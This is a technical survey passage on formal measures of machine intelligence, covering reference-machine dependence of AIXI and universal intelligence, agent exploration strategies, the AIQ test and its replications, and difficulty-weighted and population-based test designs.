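One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the examiner's machine. The examiner finds AIXI's first action and chooses a machine that gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where that action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most ε, while the best policies score at least 1 − ε.

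Conversely, any computable policy π can come within ε of the maximum score on a suitable reference machine. Leike and Hutter's example is a policy that does nothing, which is almost the most intelligent behaviour on a machine with the appropriate dogmatic prior. In Leike's version of the prior, the punishing environments match the ordinary ones for as long as the agent follows π, so π's score stays the same, while every policy that departs from π early loses most of its later reward. If the examiner wants π to score almost 1, a simpler mixture can put a weight of 0.999 on an environment that gives reward 1 for as long as the agent follows π.

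The invariance theorem limits how far a change of machine can move a score. If the complexities on two machines differ by at most c bits, each weight on one machine is at least 2^(−c) times the corresponding weight on the other, and the same holds for each agent's score. An agent that scores more than 4^c times as much as another on one machine therefore stays ahead on the other. But if the weights treat high and low rewards alike, the random agent gets half of the total available, so no agent can score even twice as much as the random agent. A difference of one bit between the machines already raises the required ratio to 4, so the theorem can't guarantee that any agent stays ahead of the random agent.

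### Comparing agents without weights

One way to try to avoid the problem with the weights is to compare policies one environment at a time. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which seemed to be a merit that did not depend on the reference machine.

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history. One can write an environment that replays this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π does and 0 forever if it does not. The other policy scores lower than π there, which contradicts the assumption. The program for this environment needs only a finite history and one action,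 so it exists even when no program can compute π. Leike extended the proof to stochastic policies.

Pareto optimality can rule out a policy when the class of environments is small. On the button machine, the learner switches buttons after a failure. The reverse policy leaves button a if the first press is rewarded and stays with it otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the reverse policy's values on the four goals are 0.1, 0, 0 and 1, and the learner's are 1, 0.9, 0 and 1, so the learner is at least as good on every goal and better on two. This changes if the class also includes an environment that rewards the first press and keeps giving rewards only if the agent then switches buttons. The reverse policy gets 1 there and the learner gets 0.1. A policy that presses a once and then b forever still dominates the reverse policy, but it does worse in an environment that gives nothing for the first press and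 then gives rewards only if the agent stays with its button. For every rival policy, the set of all computable environments contains one where the reverse policy does better, so Pareto optimality can't rule the reverse policy out. Each of these environments needs only a finite number of internal states, so much smaller classes have the same problem.

### Whether the bad machines are unnatural

The objection that nobody would choose such machines needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't mention the rankings one would like to see. The theorems show that bad machines exist, but someone who counts program lengths in an ordinary programming language has not deliberately put a weight of 0.999 on hell. Leike and Hutter agree that the bad machines are unnatural and hope that their proofs will help in the search for a natural one.

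Hutter had suggested that an acceptable machine should have a short compiler on the reference machine. One could also ask for a short compiler for the reference machine on the new machine. Short compilers are meant to leave little room for machines on which complicated and unusual environments have tiny programs.

Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their two priors, and Leike added a third, the Gödel prior. It is designed to defeat AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that only runs programs for which it finds a proof that they do not overstate their own value. The prior's reference machine also searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, and would output an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine computes exactly what U does. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl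 never finds the proofs it needs and has no program to run.

| Prior | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U imitate itself. A limit on compiler length might help against the indifference prior, since a lifetime of 1,000 steps allows up to 1,000 extra bits in the last column. It does little against the dogmatic prior, because running U on the bad machine takes at most 10 extra bits with ε = 0.001 and at most 2 with ε = 1/4. The other compiler is also short when π and ε have short descriptions, as "do nothing" and 1/4 do. For the policy that predicts every third digit, two bits could be enough to make AIXI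 worse than a coin, provided AIXI's estimates of the policy's value stay above 1/4 from the start. A compiler between two ordinary programming languages is usually far longer than that, so a limit strict enough to exclude dogmatic machines would also exclude most harmless ones.

Leike and Hutter point out a more basic defect in the test. It measures compilers against a reference machine, and the choice of that machine also needs justification, so requiring a short compiler only replaces one arbitrary choice with another.

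In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid privileging any one universal machine. He used the lengths of the compilers between machines to define the probability that one machine simulates another. He then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over all universal machines that this simulation process leaves unchanged. This would have given each machine a weight that did not depend on where the process started. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable, but no stationary distribution exists.

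Recent work has not found a natural machine either. Young averages over all universal machines, weighting each by a second prior. He proves that the result is again an ordinary universal prior, and that every universal prior can arise in this way. Averaging therefore does not single out a machine, because the choice of weights is as arbitrary as the choice of machine. Young sees this as a partial answer to Hutter's question about natural machines, because if some group of machines is better for induction, the weights that define it cannot be arbitrary. In his setting, data can shift the weights towards the machines that fit it, whereas the weights in Υ stay fixed.

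Another approach is for everyone to agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would converge on because each expects the others to choose it. People could still write programs in their preferred language by adding an interpreter, and the paper argues that the choice of machine then matters little for its results on induction. Agreement would make published capability scores comparable, but it would give no reason to think that the agent with the higher score is more capable, since a different convention might have reversed the order.

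Müller now takes a different approach in work on the philosophy of physics, where he defends a theory in which algorithmic probability determines what an observer will experience next. In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) restrict the theory's statistical claims to those that hold for every universal machine. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), including Hutter, also prove a general result of this kind in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. They show that, for agents that predict their own actions along with their surroundings, a universal prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment. Very few claims about Υ would meet McQueen and Müller's standard. Every score lies strictly between 0 and 1 on every machine, for example, but Leike and Hutter's results rule out any general claim that one computable agent outranks another.

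### What extra exploration repairs and what it costs

AIXI fails partly because it explores too little, and this is true for every universal prior, not just the strange ones. Laurent Orseau proved that for each of them there is a computable environment in which AIXI eventually settles for a reward of 1/2 per step although it could get 1. At some point, AIXI expects to lose more reward by trying something else than it would gain. If the environment then changes so that the untried action gives more reward, AIXI never finds out.

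Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI. It normally maximises expected reward, but when it expects to learn enough about its environment, it spends one effective horizon choosing the actions that teach it most. The effective horizon is the number of future steps that still count noticeably. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means the gap between its value and the best value available from its current situation, averaged over all steps so far, shrinks to zero. This holds in every computable environment and for every reference machine, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

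Thompson sampling also lets an agent eventually overcome a dogmatic prior, though the prior can slow it down. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. Leike proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero, without any condition on how the horizon grows.

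Thompson sampling can lose much more reward than the policy that maximises expected reward. Leike describes a bandit with one arm that gives a reward slightly below 1, one hidden arm that gives 1, and many arms that give 0. Suppose the first arm gives 0.99, there are 100 others, and the agent plays 100 times. The policy that maximises expected reward always plays the first arm and loses about 1 in total compared with someone who knew the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

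The harm is greater where mistakes are irreversible. BayesExp has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous, because any trap might contain something valuable. An agent in a trap also counts as asymptotically optimal, since the definition compares it with the best it can still do, and in a trap every action is equally bad. Leike credits Toby Ord with this summary of the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

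No agent can escape this, as a pair of environments called heaven and hell illustrates. In one, taking action α first leads to reward forever and taking β first leads to punishment forever. In the other, the outcomes are swapped, so any first action leads to permanent punishment in one of the two. Better guarantees need an assumption about the environment. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly can eventually get almost as much reward from then on as one that has acted well from the start. In such environments, and with suitable discounting, the average reward per step that Thompson sampling loses compared with the best policy shrinks to zero.

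Exploration can help an agent overcome its own bad prior, but not the examiner's. When the examiner puts a weight of 0.999 on heaven and hell, the agent's first action determines almost all of the score before the agent has learned anything. Asymptotic optimality cannot replace Υ as a measure either. It does not depend on the reference machine, but it concerns only the limit, so an agent can waste any finite number of steps and still qualify. It also does not rank the agents that qualify.

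## The AIQ test, a computable estimate of universal intelligence

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) chose one reference machine and turned Υ into a test that runs on an ordinary computer. They call the score the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), though they acknowledge that, like a modern IQ score, it isn't actually a quotient. They wanted a tool for comparing learning agents and some evidence on whether a simple, fairly natural reference machine ranks agents sensibly.

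### Random programs in place of Kolmogorov complexity

Υ needs K(μ) for every environment, and K is uncomputable. Legg and Veness avoid it by drawing programs at random. If a coin toss decides each bit until the program is complete, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so the sampling supplies the weights by itself. The agent π plays once in each of N sampled programs, and the score is the plain average of its results:

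AIQ(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N

The weights differ slightly from those in Υ because every program for an environment now counts, not only the shortest. An environment with one 10-bit program and 512 programs of 20 bits gets 1.5 times the weight it would get from the 10-bit program alone. Counting every program saves a lot of computing because the examiner doesn't have to find the shortest one. The C-test, an earlier test that also uses program length, had to run more than 2 trillion programs to establish the complexity of a single 15-symbol program. In the AIQ test, however, the examiner knows only the length of one program for each environment, not the environment's complexity.

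Legg and Veness also changed how rewards add up. Υ includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, but nobody can tell whether a random program respects that limit. Discounting would keep the total finite, but it gives the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most. They instead used episodes of a fixed length in which every cycle counts equally. Episode length is an adjustable parameter of the kind Legg and Hutter had tried to keep out of the definition.

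### Environments written in BF

The reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language created by Urban Müller. A BF program works on a row of cells, each holding a small number. A pointer marks the current cell. Legg and Veness added an instruction for randomness to the original eight.

| Symbol | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `>` and `<` | Move the pointer one cell right or left |
| `+` and `-` | Add 1 to the current cell or subtract 1 |
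| `,` | Read the next input symbol into the current cell |
| `.` | Write the current cell to the output |
| `[` and `]` | Repeat the code between them while the current cell is not zero |
| `%` | Put a random symbol in the current cell |

In each cycle the program receives the agent's current and earlier actions as input. The first symbol it writes is the reward, scaled to between −100 and 100, and the second is the observation. The standard setting has five symbols, 0 to 4, so the agent has five possible actions.

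The program `,..` reads an action and writes it twice. If the first input symbol is the latest action and the reward levels are evenly spaced, action 0 earns −100 and action 4 earns 100, which an agent can learn within a few cycles. The program `%.,.` writes a random reward and then repeats the action as the observation, so no agent can influence its reward.

BF has ten symbols, counting `%` and the marker that ends a program. If all ten are equally likely, each added symbol makes a particular program ten times less likely. But there are also nine times as many programs, so the total probability of each length is only a tenth lower than that of the length before. Legg and Veness drew 200,000 programs and found that almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, while a significant share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols did not look very interesting to them, and many with about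 30 seemed incomprehensible.

Some random programs never stop, so Legg and Veness allow 1,000 computation steps per cycle and discard any program that exceeds the limit. They also end a cycle when the program tries to write more than a reward and an observation, and with this rule about 90% of programs stay within the limit. They delete code that cancels itself out, such as `+-`, and discard programs that never read or never write. Each rule alters the prior. For example, a program that needs 1,001 steps in any cycle gets a weight of zero.

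The first bit of every program decides whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. Both values are equally likely, so an environment that gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does will give −100 just as often, and adds nothing to any agent's score on average. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected AIQ of 0. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed this baseline in 2010.

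### Getting a precise score from fewer programs

An agent's reward varies a great deal from one program to the next. The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of programs, so halving it takes four times as many programs, and each may need 100,000 cycles of play. Running the test on several processor cores made it about ten times faster. Legg and Veness got the rest of the speedup from statistical methods.

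Legg and Veness's most effective technique was stratified sampling, which splits the programs into groups and samples more heavily where results vary more. Suppose that 80% of programs belong to a group where an agent's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and 20% to a group where it is 60, with the same average in both. It is best to use 60% of the runs on the smaller group, then weight each group's average by its true share. This halves the variance, so half as many programs give the same precision. Legg and Veness grouped programs by length and by the symbol patterns in them, and adjusted the sampling as results came in. They report a roughly fourfold gain. For one agent, the sampler cut the proportion of programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20% and sampled more of those with 20 to 40.

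The AIQ test also runs each program twice, the second time with the sign of the rewards flipped. If an environment ignores the agent and always gives the same reward, the two runs cancel exactly and add no noise to the estimate. The improvement was very large for the random agent, but typically less than a factor of 1.5 for the others.

It helps to compare two agents on the same programs, so that neither gets an easier sample. If each agent's score has a variance of 1 and the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is 0.2, compared with 2 for independent samples.

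### Which agents scored highest

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random chooses every action at random. Freq ignores observations and usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far. Q(0) is Q-learning, a method from 1989 that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each action after each observation. Q(λ) also credits earlier actions for a reward. HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate, which sets how much each new result changes the estimates. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and planning with randomly simulated futures.

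Each agent played episodes of various lengths, up to 100,000 cycles, with the settings that worked best for it. Every test used 10,000 sampled programs, except those of MC-AIXI, which needs far more computing time. Legg and Veness published the scores as a graph with 95% confidence intervals. At 100,000 cycles the order from lowest to highest was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI, as they had expected. In shorter episodes all the learners scored lower and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, but the order of the others did not change. MC-AIXI learns slowly, so whether it ranks first depends on the length of the episode, much as the choice between two policies on the button machine depended on the discount rate.

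In separate runs of 50,000 cycles, MC-AIXI's score rose whenever it simulated more futures before each action. Giving its model more of the recent history seemed to stop helping at a depth of 8.

The agents' order is only modest evidence for the test, because Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ). Once each agent has its best settings, Q(λ) can score below Q(0) only through sampling error or an incomplete search for those settings. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct, but an experiment can show that the theory behaves as expected when it is approximated.

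Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiment with newly sampled programs. His slides, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), compare each agent's best result with the original. A positive difference means the agent scored higher in the replication.

| Cycles per episode | Freq | Q(0) | Q(λ) | HLQ(λ) | MC-AIXI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −0.1 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.5 ± 0.6 | 3.5 ± 1.8 |
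| 3,000 | 0.2 ± 0.6 | −0.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.7 | 2.5 ± 1.6 |
| 10,000 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −0.1 ± 1.9 |
| 30,000 | −0.4 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 | −1.6 ± 1.7 |
| 100,000 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents came within 1.4 points of their original scores, and the order of the agents by best score stayed the same. MC-AIXI differed more, probably because Legg and Veness had not published its settings.

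Vadinský tested MC-AIXI with 840 different settings, and its AIQ at 100,000 cycles averaged 47.5. The average was 51.9 when the agent looked two to five steps ahead, explored less over time and used the shortest history, but 26.8 when it looked one step ahead, explored at a constant rate and used longer histories. He observes that an agent's settings often affected the score more than the choice of agent. A single AIQ for MC-AIXI therefore partly measures how thoroughly someone searched for good settings.

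### Whether the order survives a change of machine

Legg and Veness call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying problem with Υ. A machine like Lisp, a language built around lists, would favour environments that can be described briefly using lists. One like Prolog, which works with logical rules, would favour environments with a logical structure. A more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would bring the test closer to real tasks, but it would be much harder to build.

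They varied the BF reference machine, trying 2, 10 and 20 symbols, longer observations, reward and observation in reverse order, discounted rewards and a higher computation limit. More symbols and longer observations slowed learning, and discounting had the same effect as shorter episodes. The higher limit made no measurable difference. They judged the results "relatively robust to minor modifications of the reference machine" but noted that BF was the only machine they had tried.

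All of these machines are similar, so the check is weak evidence about a test built on Lisp. It also can't rule out the adversarial machines that Leike and Hutter later constructed, some of which differ from an ordinary machine by only a few bits of program length. It can show that the order doesn't depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the number of symbols, when the examiner isn't trying to favour any agent. A reversal would be more informative, because a single one between two reasonable settings would prove that the order is fragile.

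Vadinský found that raising the number of symbols lowered the score of every learner except Freq. MC-AIXI's score fell the most, and the ranking by best score changed. The average score with 20 symbols differed significantly from the averages with 2, 5 and 10. Longer observations changed little except MC-AIXI's rank. He suspects that the agents' settings suited the five-symbol machine too closely, in which case new settings might restore the original ranking. But retuning every agent for every machine gives each one a chance to adapt to the weights before the test starts.

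Legg and Veness wanted to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. They expected AIXI to score well on any reference machine after such practice. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior is a counterexample, because it can keep AIXI following a fixed policy during practice too.

### Uninformative programs and the scale of the score

The published replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on its machine and settings, and that it may be too simple, given the small differences between agents. Vadinský looked for the causes in his dissertation, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems* (2018). About 17% of the sampled programs returned random rewards, like `%.,.` above, and at least 74% contained pointless code despite the clean-up.

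The random programs add noise without helping to distinguish between agents, and they lower the highest achievable score. If 17% of the programs give every agent an average of 0, no agent's expected score can exceed 83, and programs that ignore the agent in other ways lower the limit further. Nobody knows the highest achievable AIQ, so a score of 50 does not mean an agent achieved half of what was possible.

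Vadinský's extensions remove more of these programs. Saving intermediate results cut the running time by 30%, and stopping once the rewards had converged cut it by more than 40% again. He also proposes measures of how quickly an agent's score converges, which can distinguish agents whose final scores are nearly equal.

Another extension sets a minimum program length, which makes the test harder and the results less dependent on the reference machine. The dependence may fall because the quirks of a language show most in its shortest programs. The minimum also moves the test away from Υ, which gives the simplest environments the greatest weight. A minimum of 11 symbols would have excluded almost 40% of Legg and Veness's sample. Stratified sampling also spends less time on short programs, but it restores their weight in the final average.

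More recent work with the test seems to come mostly from Vadinský's university in Prague. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods that train a neural network to choose actions, Vanilla Policy Gradient and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). With enough training, their best scores were comparable to Q-learning's. With little training, the gaps were large. Both methods started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than Vanilla Policy Gradient. Kurek (2024), in *Vyhodnocení agenta SARSA v testu algoritmického IQ*, a Czech bachelor's thesis, tested SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning.

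Q-learning dates from 1989, MC-AIXI from 2010 and PPO from 2017. PPO and Q-learning may have tied more because of the test's design than because they are equally capable. With five actions and one observation symbol, Q-learning has only 25 combinations to record, so a neural network gains little from its ability to generalise across many situations.

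## Tests that weight environments by difficulty, realism or social content

The AIQ environments may be too simple to separate a neural network from Q-learning, and they are simple because the weights favour low complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimate in *Measuring universal intelligence* that under weights of 2^(−K), where K is an environment's complexity in bits, the roughly 16 environments of 4 bits or less would hold some 95% of the total weight. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. Several proposals therefore keep the average but change the weights to favour environments that are harder or closer to the ones people and animals live in.

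### The anytime intelligence test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test for any agent, fast or slow, whether an ape, a person or a program. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs.

They first restrict the test to reward-sensitive environments, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of steps. This excludes environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does, and the heaven and hell environments that Leike and Hutter used, where the agent's actions after the first make no difference. Even ordinary draughts is excluded, because in some positions every move loses. A designer could readmit it by scoring a loss after 45 moves higher than a loss after 25.

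Each environment must also be balanced, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent that acts at random averages 0. Otherwise, a fast agent could collect a lot of reward by acting at random in environments where random actions earn a positive reward on average. In one example there are three buttons, each with a cell above it, and in every round a white ball and a black ball appear in two of the cells. The button under the white ball gives a reward of 1, the one under the black ball −1, and the third 0. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements: empty-white-black, empty-black-white, white-empty-black and white-black-empty. An agent that always presses the first button averages 1/2, because the white ball is above it half the time and the black ball never is. Always pressing the second or the third button averages −1/4, pressing at random averages 0, and pressing the button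 under the white ball earns 1 every round.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replace K with the length of the environment's program plus the binary logarithm of the longest time the program takes to respond. A 20-bit program that needs at most 1,024 steps per response has a complexity of 30. This measure is computable if the number of interactions is fixed, and it keeps very slow environments out of the early levels.

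The test starts at complexity level 1 and gives the agent one microsecond. After each environment, it multiplies the level by 1 + r/2, where r is the agent's average reward in that environment, and multiplies the time by 1.5. An agent at level 10 that averages 0.4 goes up to 12, and if it then averages −0.5, it drops to 9. The test never repeats an environment, and when a level has no unused environments left, it moves up regardless of the agent's reward. The final score is the unweighted average of the rewards from all environments.

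The rule for changing levels makes a plain average reflect difficulty. As long as rewards are moderate, the sum of an agent's rewards is roughly twice the natural logarithm of the level it has climbed to. After the same number of environments, an agent that has climbed to level 100 therefore scores about twice as much as one that has climbed to level 10. Under this rule, an agent gains nothing by failing on purpose to get easier environments, because the low rewards count too. An agent could also act at random until its average happens to be positive and then stop, so the test discards recent rewards when the agent rests. If an agent takes ten actions in the first tenth of the time and then does nothing, only the reward for the first action counts.

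The time rule penalizes slow agents heavily. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe accept that such agents collect many zeros at the start, and they argue, correctly, that speed matters less the longer the test lasts. But the effect fades extremely slowly. With a starting time of one microsecond, each of the first 35 environments lasts less than a second, and the fiftieth ends about 21 minutes after the test begins. A person who needs a second to press anything gets 0 in those 35 and cannot score above 0.3 over all 50, even with perfect play in the rest. To bring the share of zeros down to 35 in 100, the test would have to run for more than 25,000 years. An examiner who knows how fast the examinee is can begin with longer times, but scores from different starting times are hard to compare. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also define a version that counts interactions instead of seconds. They suggest running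 both, since an agent that does badly on the timed version and well on the other is probably slow but intelligent.

The score still depends on the reference machine, though less than Υ does. Because environments never repeat, no single one can carry 99.9% of the weight in a long test, as one can on the machines that Leike and Hutter constructed. Requiring environments to be balanced and reward-sensitive gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the agent's first action leads either to a region where every later reward is 0.99 or 1, depending on its actions, or to one where every later reward is −1 or −0.99. If a random agent is equally likely to end up in either, the environment is balanced, and it is reward-sensitive because later actions still make a small difference. Yet the first action determines almost the whole result. A machine that filled the lower levels with variations on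 this environment would favour agents that happen to choose the right first action. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention requiring a minimum difference between the rewards as a remedy.

### Difficulty as the effort of finding a good policy

A complex environment can still be easy. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe imagine one with two actions in which every sequence of actions leads somewhere simple, except for one sequence of n actions that opens a complicated region. With n = 20, an agent acting at random has less than one chance in a million of entering that region, so for practical purposes the environment is simple. Go, by contrast, has short rules but takes a great deal of skill to play well.

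Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, traces the confusion to the step from sequences to environments. In the C-test, his earlier test for humans and machines, the test-taker gives the next letter in a series. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g because two series alternate. The difficulty of an item is the length of the shortest program for the series plus the logarithm of that program's running time. In a letter series the program that generates the problem is also the solution, so one number describes both. In an interactive environment the two are different, and Hernández-Orallo argues that difficulty should be measured on the policy that solves the task.

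The C-test also treats the weights differently from Υ. It takes N series at each difficulty h from 1 to H, finds the share that the subject gets right, and adds these shares up:

score = Σ h^e · (share correct at difficulty h)

With e = 0 all levels count the same, and with e = 1 a level counts in proportion to its difficulty. Hernández-Orallo considers it intuitive that hard problems should count for more than easy ones, or at least no less. Under Υ they count for less. His preference allows different values of e, and the choice can change how agents rank. For example, an agent that solves everything at levels 1 to 6 and nothing at levels 7 to 10 scores 6 with e = 0 and 21 with e = 1, while an agent that solves 55% at every level scores 5.5 and 30.25.

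Grading environments by difficulty depends less on the choice of reference machine than weighting them by probability. If two reference machines differ by at most c bits, switching between them can change a weight of 2^(−K) by a factor of 2^c, but it moves a difficulty measured in bits by at most c levels. Hernández-Orallo points out that the invariance theorem is therefore more useful for complexities than for probabilities. The advantage is small at the low end of the scale, where even a five-bit shift would scramble the order of C-test items with difficulties between 9 and 14.

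*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable policy, including those spent trying and verifying candidates. The definition is based on Leonid Levin's search procedure, which runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. The procedure finds a policy that is L bits long and runs for S steps after roughly 2^L × S steps, which gives a difficulty of L + log₂ S. For example, a 20-bit policy that runs for 1,024 steps has a difficulty of 30.

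Whether a policy is acceptable depends on a threshold, which Hernández-Orallo calls the tolerance. Suppose the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 80% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.2, always answering "yes" is acceptable and the task is trivial. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent has to work out the answers. A task's difficulty is therefore undefined until someone sets the tolerance. Where chance affects the results, the examiner must also run repeated trials and choose how confident to be that a policy meets the threshold.

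Difficulty also depends on the feedback an agent receives. Opening a four-digit lock may take 10,000 attempts, but if the lock clicks after each correct digit, 40 are enough. The final policy is the same in both cases, but finding it takes about 13.3 bits of search effort without the clicks and 5.3 with them. The difficulty of a single question also cannot be judged in isolation. If a test contained only one sum, however long, the shortest solution would be to memorise the answer. Hernández-Orallo therefore defines the difficulty of an instance relative to a task with many instances.

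Psychologists usually estimate difficulty without any theory. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) observes that they generally calculate an item's difficulty from the results of earlier tests on the same population. This works well for people but gives no common scale for a dolphin and a computer. Hernández-Orallo's definition needs no population, but it depends on the reference machine, the tolerance and a particular model of search. That model fits some test subjects badly. Researchers have tested animals from angelfish to elephants on choosing the smaller or larger of two quantities. Many animals pick the larger amount of food without any training because they evolved to do so. The number of steps needed to find the policy from scratch is therefore a poor guide to how hard the task is for them.

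### Humans and a Q-learning program on the same test

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified form of the anytime test to 20 people and to Q-learning, one of the agents in the AIQ test. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department. The test had no time pressure and did not adapt to the examinee.

Each environment was a small network of cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved around it in a repeating pattern and left positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The examinee could see the whole network but had to work out which figure was which, and then follow Good or predict where it would go. The seven exercises had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 steps each, for a total of 350 steps. For the human participants, neutral symbols stood for the figures, because an image such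 as a skull would reveal which one was Evil. The researchers chose the program's settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each.

| | Humans | Q-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation of reward with complexity | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Q-learning scored slightly higher than the humans, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The published statistics imply a 95% interval for its lead of about −0.05 to 0.09. The experiment was therefore too small to show that the two were equal, but it makes a large human advantage on this test very unlikely.

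The number of cells had no significant effect on rewards. Rewards tended to be lower when the compressed pattern that Good and Evil followed was longer. The length of that pattern is a rough measure of complexity, the variable on which the theory bases its scale, but it explains only about 7% of the variation in the human results and 20% in the program's.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blamed the test rather than concluding that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. They listed circumstances that mostly favoured the program, such as its tuned settings and the short, fixed patterns. Longer exercises would not necessarily help, because Q-learning needs many interactions and the participants already found some of the patterns very hard. The researchers thought the main fault was probably the distribution of environments. A universal prior favours very simple patterns, and even its complex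 environments allow almost no rich interaction. The environments also do not reward knowledge that builds up from one task to the next.

This argument rests on the assumption that people are more intelligent than Q-learning, so that a test which fails to show it should be rejected. Legg and Veness reasoned the same way when they counted it in AIQ's favour that the agents finished in the expected order. Someone who accepted Υ as the definition of intelligence could reply that the test was right, and Legg and Hutter themselves allowed for such a result. So we can check the weights against the ranking only if we already trust some judgement about who should win.

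### Environments populated by other agents

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, proposed a replacement for the universal prior. They argue that under this prior, the chance of meeting another agent is almost zero on most reference machines. The prior would therefore suit an intelligence test for a place without other agents, such as Mars, but human intelligence developed among other living things. They cite a comparison in which chimpanzees and young children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others.

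Their Darwin-Wallace distribution, named after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, starts from two universal priors. One covers environments and the other covers agents, which are also programs. A draw from the first and m independent draws from the second make up a starting world. All the agents have the same possible actions and observations, so that none has a better body than the rest. The world then runs, and after each step every agent dies with probability

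d = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

where R is its average reward so far and δ and ε are small constants. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an agent that averages 0.8 has a 2% chance of dying at each step, and one that averages −0.8 has a 10% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. From time to time, with a small probability c per step, a fresh environment replaces the old one while the agents stay. An agent adapted only to one environment then loses its advantage.

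After i steps, some kinds of agent are more common than they were at the start. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i combines these new weights for agents with the original weights for environments. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest using it in place of the universal prior in the existing definitions of intelligence. The distribution of degree 0 is the starting distribution, and at higher degrees an examinee is more likely to be placed among agents that have survived alongside others.

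This is evolution without reproduction, inheritance or mutation. If every replacement comes from the original prior, an agent whose shortest program is 100 bits long appears only about once in 2^100 draws, however well it would perform. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also allow replacements drawn from the current distribution, which would let successful kinds of agent spread but would not create new kinds any faster.

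The paper acknowledges that the distribution is uncomputable in several ways and that i, m, c and the death rule are open choices, which gives infinitely many definitions of intelligence. It also notes that some reference machine probably has a universal prior that approximately matches the distribution. In that case, the proposal amounts to choosing a particular machine for Υ and giving a biological reason for the choice.

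Because nobody can compute the distribution, the proposal is to approximate it in stages. An examiner puts agents of unknown ability into a shared environment, removes those that earn the least reward, and adds new ones. Agents certified at one degree are then used to populate the test for the next degree. Unlike the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a machine from a person, this process could continue past the human level.

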